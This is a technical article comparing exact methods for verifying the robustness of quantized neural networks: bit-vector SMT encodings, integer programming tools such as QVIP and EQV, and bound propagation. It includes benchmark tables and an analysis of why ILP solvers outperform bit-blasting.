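The shift alone would round down, and the added 8 makes it round half up instead. At (10, 2), s is 58, or 111010 in binary, and dropping the last four bits leaves 11, which is 3. At (2, 2), the shift gives −1, and the if-then-else term returns 0. The complete formula joins four such definitions with the bounds on the inputs and the condition z₁ ≥ z₂. It needs no big-M constant or ε, because the solver's integers behave exactly like the device's.

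An SMT solver usually decides such a formula by "bit-blasting". It creates one Boolean variable per bit, replaces every operation with logic gates, and writes the gates as clauses (statements of the form "a or not b or c") for a SAT solver. Adding two numbers takes one full adder per bit. A full adder adds two bits and a carry, and takes 14 clauses to describe. Multiplying by a constant takes further additions; for example, 9x is computed as 8x + x. The sum s above needs four 14-bit additions, or about 800 clauses.

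In an image network, a neuron with 784 inputs needs about 2,000 additions of more than 20 bits each if the magnitudes of its 6-bit weights are spread evenly. That makes at least 40,000 full adders and over half a million clauses before any simplification, whereas the inequality encoding needs two constraints for the same sum. Giacobbe and colleagues, who introduced the bit-vector encoding for networks of several bits, made it practical for small networks by reordering the long sums. They also found that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halves the running time on average.

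### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, added three simplifications. Two of them rely on interval analysis.

Dead branch removal deletes the if-then-else cases that no input in the region can reach. At radius 4 around (10, 2), the running example starts with eight if-then-else terms, two per neuron. Only the test for t < 0 in the first hidden neuron survives. (As printed, the paper's condition for dropping both tests also covers this neuron, whose range is −4 to 8. The correct condition must be that the whole range lies between the clipping limits.)

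Minimum bit allocation gives each sum only the bits it needs. The earlier encoding uses 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits for a sum of n products of k-bit numbers, which gives the 14 bits above. If the sum is known to lie between lb and ub, ⌈1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)⌉ bits are enough. At radius 4, the first hidden neuron's sum ranges from −58 to 134 and needs 9 bits, and the second neuron's sum ranges from 152 to 446 and needs 10.

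Redundant multiplication elimination reuses products. If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the second product is the first shifted left by one bit. The heuristic sorts the weights leaving a neuron by size and, for each weight, looks for an earlier one that is equal to it, its negative, or smaller by a factor that is a power of two. None of the weights in the running example match. In a layer with 64 neurons and 6-bit weights, however, each input needs at most 16 multiplications, because every magnitude up to 32 is an odd number from 1 to 31 times a power of two.

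Henzinger and colleagues tested the simplifications on a 6-bit MNIST network with radii from 1 to 4, using the SMT solver Boolector. They then switched off one technique at a time:

| Version | Solved, of 391 tasks | Total time on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without shared products | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimum bit-widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without dead branch removal | 88 | 83.2 hours |
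| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Dead branch removal accounts for nearly all of the gain. The older encoding, which uses none of the techniques, solved 115 tasks with the same SAT solver, slightly more than the other two techniques solved without dead branch removal. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two techniques link more variables together and so hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting. This can only be part of the reason, because local search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

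The reported speed-up is more than three orders of magnitude. The median time per solved task fell from 8,803 to 5 seconds, but the first figure was measured with an older SAT solver, Lingeling. Replacing Lingeling with CaDiCaL in the old encoding reduced the median to 2,798 seconds and raised the number of solved tasks from 63 to 115. Each median also covers only the tasks solved by the version it describes.

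### What the PSPACE-hardness result assumes

Henzinger and colleagues gave their PSPACE-hardness theorem as part of the reason verifiers for quantized networks scale poorly, but the theorem does not apply to networks like the ones they tested. Their proof translates logical formulas of the form "for every a there is a b such that…" into verification problems. Each variable in the formula becomes one neuron, and each bit of that neuron holds the variable's value for one combination of values of the "for every" variables. With k such variables, a neuron therefore needs 2^k bits. A property written in bitwise logic then checks all the combinations at once. For k = 30 the neurons are more than a billion bits wide, yet the problem description stays short because the width is written as a ten-digit number. An 8-bit neuron has room for only three "for every" variables. If the network's numbers are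 instead written out at their actual width, as in the fixed-precision case of Alsmann and colleagues, one can guess an input, run the network and check the property in polynomial time. The problem is then in NP, like integer programming, so an ILP solver can decide it without contradicting the theorem.

### QVIP against the bit-vector tool

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved tool of Henzinger and colleagues on four 6-bit networks, with a two-hour limit per task. They took two of the networks and the choice of images from the earlier work. The SMT tool can use only one thread, so the table gives QVIP's results on one thread too. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks the SMT tool solved, followed by the percentage QVIP solved.

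| Network | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 hidden units | 100 / 100 | 93.9 / 100 | 72.9 / 100 | 54.6 / 100 |
| MNIST, 100 hidden units | 83.7 / 100 | 22 / 97 | 4.2 / 94.8 | 0 / 80.8 |
| MNIST, hidden layers of 64 and 32 | 42 / 98 | 6.1 / 85.7 | 0 / 43.8 | 0 / 20.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 hidden units | 87.4 / 100 | 81.1 / 100 | 60.4 / 100 | 40.9 / 97.7 |

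QVIP solved at least as many tasks as the SMT tool in every cell. For the 64-unit MNIST network at radius 4, the 53 tasks that both tools solved took the SMT tool 4,800 seconds in total and QVIP 10.6. QVIP solved the other 44 in about 17 seconds each, while the SMT tool had finished none of them after two hours. Over all the tasks that the SMT tool solved, it took about 49,400 seconds and QVIP took 146, so QVIP was about 340 times faster. This factor ranges from 24 to nearly 3,900 across cells, so the "two orders of magnitude" that Zhang and colleagues claim is a fair summary.

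The comparison does not seem to have put the SMT tool at a disadvantage. On the 64-unit MNIST network, Henzinger and colleagues had solved 99, 94, 71 and 54 tasks at the four radii, and the rerun solved 99, 93, 70 and 53. The original time limit must have been longer than two hours, since the older encoding averaged more than five hours per solved MNIST task with Lingeling. The extra time gained only one task at each of the three larger radii.

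Some details of the setup are unclear:

- Henzinger and colleagues describe their network as having hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and their count of 52,650 parameters fits that description exactly. Zhang and colleagues list the network they took from them as having a single hidden layer of 64. The matching results suggest that both groups ran the same network, but one of the descriptions must be wrong.
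- The published SMT formula rounds down, while QVIP rounds to the nearest integer. If both tools follow their formulas literally, they verify slightly different networks. The effect on ordinary images must be small, because both groups count the same number of correctly classified images at every radius.
- Zhang and colleagues write that they tested the network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST images, but their tables list it under MNIST. The tables are almost certainly right, since the network classified 196 of the 200 images correctly.
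- QVIP's time at radius 1 on the 64-unit MNIST network averages 6 milliseconds per task. This is hardly long enough to build a model with about 100,000 terms, so the times probably cover only the solver. On easy tasks, building the model may take longer than solving it.

More threads helped QVIP mainly on hard tasks. On the Fashion-MNIST network at radius 1, the 76 tasks that the SMT tool could solve took QVIP 0.80 seconds on one thread and 1.29 on 28. The remaining 11 took 993 seconds on one thread and 48 on 28. Both tools failed to solve one Fashion-MNIST task within 24 hours.

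### Why the integer program is faster

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the performance gap comes from the many if-then-else operations in the SMT formula, its binary representation of constants and bit-widths, and the completely different ways the two kinds of solver search.

The evidence that if-then-else operations explain the speed difference is mixed. Removing the dead ones made the SMT tool much faster, so they clearly affect its speed. But the SMT tool in the comparison already removes them using interval analysis, as QVIP removes unreachable Boolean variables. The remaining clipping decisions are the same in both encodings, and an ILP solver has to branch on them too. The binary representation is a weaker explanation. It matters in the PSPACE-hardness proof, where widths are extremely large, but not at 6 bits, and trimming the bit-widths made almost no difference in the experiments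 of Henzinger and colleagues.

The difference in search is the most convincing part of the explanation. Suppose eleven letters must go into ten boxes with at most one letter per box. An LP solver adds up the constraints and gets 11 ≤ 10, which is impossible. A SAT solver given only clauses about individual letters and boxes has to work through combinations, and with standard clause learning the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of boxes. The proof at radius 5 in the running example also adds up constraints, seven of them with suitable multipliers, to reach a contradiction. A bit-blasted formula contains the same constraints but spreads them over the carry bits of many adders, and the SAT solver has to reconstruct the sum from those bits.

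If this is the main reason, the ILP solver should have the greatest advantage where a few large sums determine whether the property holds, as in a shallow network with hundreds of inputs, and the least where they don't. Results from other benchmarks fit this prediction. On binarized networks, the SAT encoding of Narodytska and colleagues solved more problems than their integer program. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs but six hidden layers, the SMT tool left fewer problems unsolved than the MILP tool of Mistry and colleagues. On MNIST, the same MILP tool clearly beat SMT, confirming the advantage in a second group's experiments.

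Zhang and colleagues tested only one SMT solver and one ILP solver, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the solver. Boolector was a reasonable choice, because other SMT solvers had done much worse in tests by Giacobbe and colleagues. Gurobi is a strong ILP solver, and a weaker one might well have lost much of the advantage. All four networks were small and fully connected, with 6-bit numbers. The comparison stops at radius 4, where most images are still robust, so it mainly measures how fast each tool proves robustness. At larger radii, counterexamples are common, and Boolector's local search might find them quickly.

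Both solvers have changed since 2022. Gurobi has had several major releases, and Boolector's developers have replaced it with a new solver, Bitwuzla. A newer SAT solver can make a large difference, as when replacing Lingeling with CaDiCaL raised the number of solved tasks from 63 to 115. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the comparison with solvers from 2025 or 2026. Related recent work makes different comparisons. For example, BFAVerifier, the bit-flip tool of Zhang and colleagues, uses Gurobi, but its baseline is a bound propagation method. The exact factor of 340 is out of date, but a newer SMT solver would have to be much faster to close a gap of that size.

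### How difficulty changes with radius and bit-width

Zhang and colleagues also ran QVIP alone on MNIST networks with 4 to 10 bits and radii up to 30. The table shows the percentage of tasks that QVIP solved within two hours on 28 threads.

| Network | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units, 4 bits | 100 | 95.9 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
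| 100 hidden units, 6 bits | 97 | 87.9 | 61 | 27.6 | 68.8 | 91.7 |
| 100 hidden units, 8 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.1 |
| 100 hidden units, 10 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Hidden layers of 64 and 32, 4 bits | 100 | 44.9 | 26 | 32.7 | 75 | 89.1 |
| Hidden layers of 64 and 32, 6 bits | 95.9 | 24.5 | 4 | 10.2 | 29.8 | 74.5 |
| Hidden layers of 64 and 32, 8 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
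| Hidden layers of 64 and 32, 10 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 4 and 6 bits, the success rate falls and then recovers as the radius grows. QVIP did worst on the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, solving only 2 of 50 tasks at radius 6. Zhang and colleagues find that the low point lies near the robustness boundary, the radius at which images stop being robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with EQV.

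In the running example, the solver has to branch to prove robustness only at radii 6 and 7, the two largest radii at which the network is robust. At larger radii, counterexamples become more frequent, from 2 among 187 inputs at radius 8 to 9 among 273 at radius 10, and a solver needs to find only one to disprove robustness.

More surprisingly, the 8-bit networks were much easier to verify than the 6-bit ones at every radius up to 20, despite their larger encodings. With 100 hidden units and radius 10, QVIP solved all the 8-bit tasks in 0.79 seconds on average, but only 27.6% of the 6-bit tasks, and those took 1,107 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues observe that the networks with more bits are also more robust, which shifts the hard tasks to larger radii. Consistent with this, the 8-bit network with 100 hidden units is harder to verify than the 6-bit one at radius 30.

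A more distant boundary may not fully explain the difference between the 8-bit and 6-bit networks. The 8-bit networks stayed easy to verify over a long range of radii, whereas the 6-bit networks with two hidden layers were already hard at radius 4. Interval analysis may have fixed more neurons in the 8-bit networks, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this separately for each bit-width. Differences in training may also contribute. Each radius also uses different test images, which adds some noise to comparisons between columns.

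Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that QVIP's running time depends heavily on a network's weights. On their network with 100 hidden units, QVIP reached the 300-second limit on every image at radius 8. On Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit network of the same shape, it took less than a second on average at radii 6 and 10. If both networks had 8 bits, QVIP was at least 300 times slower on Huang and colleagues' network. That difference is about as large as the gap between QVIP and the SMT tool, so a speed-up measured on one trained network is a poor guide to the speed-up on another.

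The comparison covered only 6-bit networks, so it has no SMT results for 8 or 10 bits. If the SMT tool's running time doubles with each extra bit, as measurements by Giacobbe and colleagues suggest, the gap should widen at 8 bits. But those measurements varied only the precision of a fixed network, and a more robust 8-bit network might be easier for the SMT tool too.

### The largest networks decided

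QVIP's networks have at most 110 neurons that compute anything. The largest network that Huang and colleagues tested with EQV has two hidden layers of 512 units, so it has 1,034 such neurons and about 670,000 parameters. With 30 minutes per image, EQV gave these results, in percent:

| Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 82 |
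| 12 | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| 16 | 0 | 22 | 78 |

A radius of 4 is about 1.6% of the brightness range, so the method is useful on this network only for very small changes to an image. If both sets of runs used the same images, the 30-minute runs decided only four more images than the 5-minute runs at radius 4, five more at radius 8 and no more at the larger radii.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to which networks a tool can handle. EQV's larger convolutional network has 784 neurons in its first layer alone, but only 1% of its images remained undecided at radius 8, compared with 16% for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The number of connections predicts difficulty better here, since the convolutional network has about 14,500 and the fully connected one about 89,000.

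Huang and colleagues say that EQV can handle networks more than twice as large as earlier approaches could. This is true in comparison with QVIP if the input pixels are counted. Without the input pixels, EQV's network is nine times as large as QVIP's largest and twice as large as the one Mistry and colleagues verified, which has two layers of 256 neurons. BFAVerifier's networks have up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but it does not model the rounding or clipping of layer outputs.

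Rounding probably makes verification harder. Huang and colleagues verified four networks before and after quantization, and verification left a larger share of images undecided for the quantized versions. Networks of this size are tiny compared with modern image classifiers, and no exact method here comes close to handling those.

### Choosing between the methods

The SMT tool is slower on image networks, but its answers don't depend on solver tolerances because a SAT solver works with true and false, not floating-point numbers. Many SAT solvers can write a proof that an independent program checks. The SMT tool is therefore good for double-checking ILP proofs on small networks. At radius 1, it confirmed all 99 results on the 64-unit MNIST network in 15 seconds. Bit-vector formulas can also directly describe wraparound, saturation inside a sum, or a property of individual bits, which all take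 extra variables in an integer program.

| | ILP | Bit-vector SMT | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Sound and complete for the modelled arithmetic, within the solver's tolerances | Sound and complete for the modelled arithmetic, with no tolerances | Sound if it rounds outward, but incomplete without splitting |
| Supported operations | Fully connected and convolutional layers, merged batch normalization, ReLU, max-pooling, any scale and zero point | Any fixed-width integer operation in principle; the tests used fully connected layers with clipped ReLUs | Weighted sums, ReLU, rounding and clipping |
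| Largest network decided | Two hidden layers of 512: 89% of images at radius 4, with help from bounds and gradient search (EQV) | One hidden layer of 100: 83.7% of images at radius 1 and none at radius 4 | Four hidden layers of 1,024: 27 of 150 bounds on quantization error at radius 3 (QEBVerif) |
| Suitable use | Final verdicts and maximum robustness radii for small image networks | Networks with few inputs, bit-level properties, and checks on ILP proofs | A first pass on any network, and tighter ranges for the exact methods |
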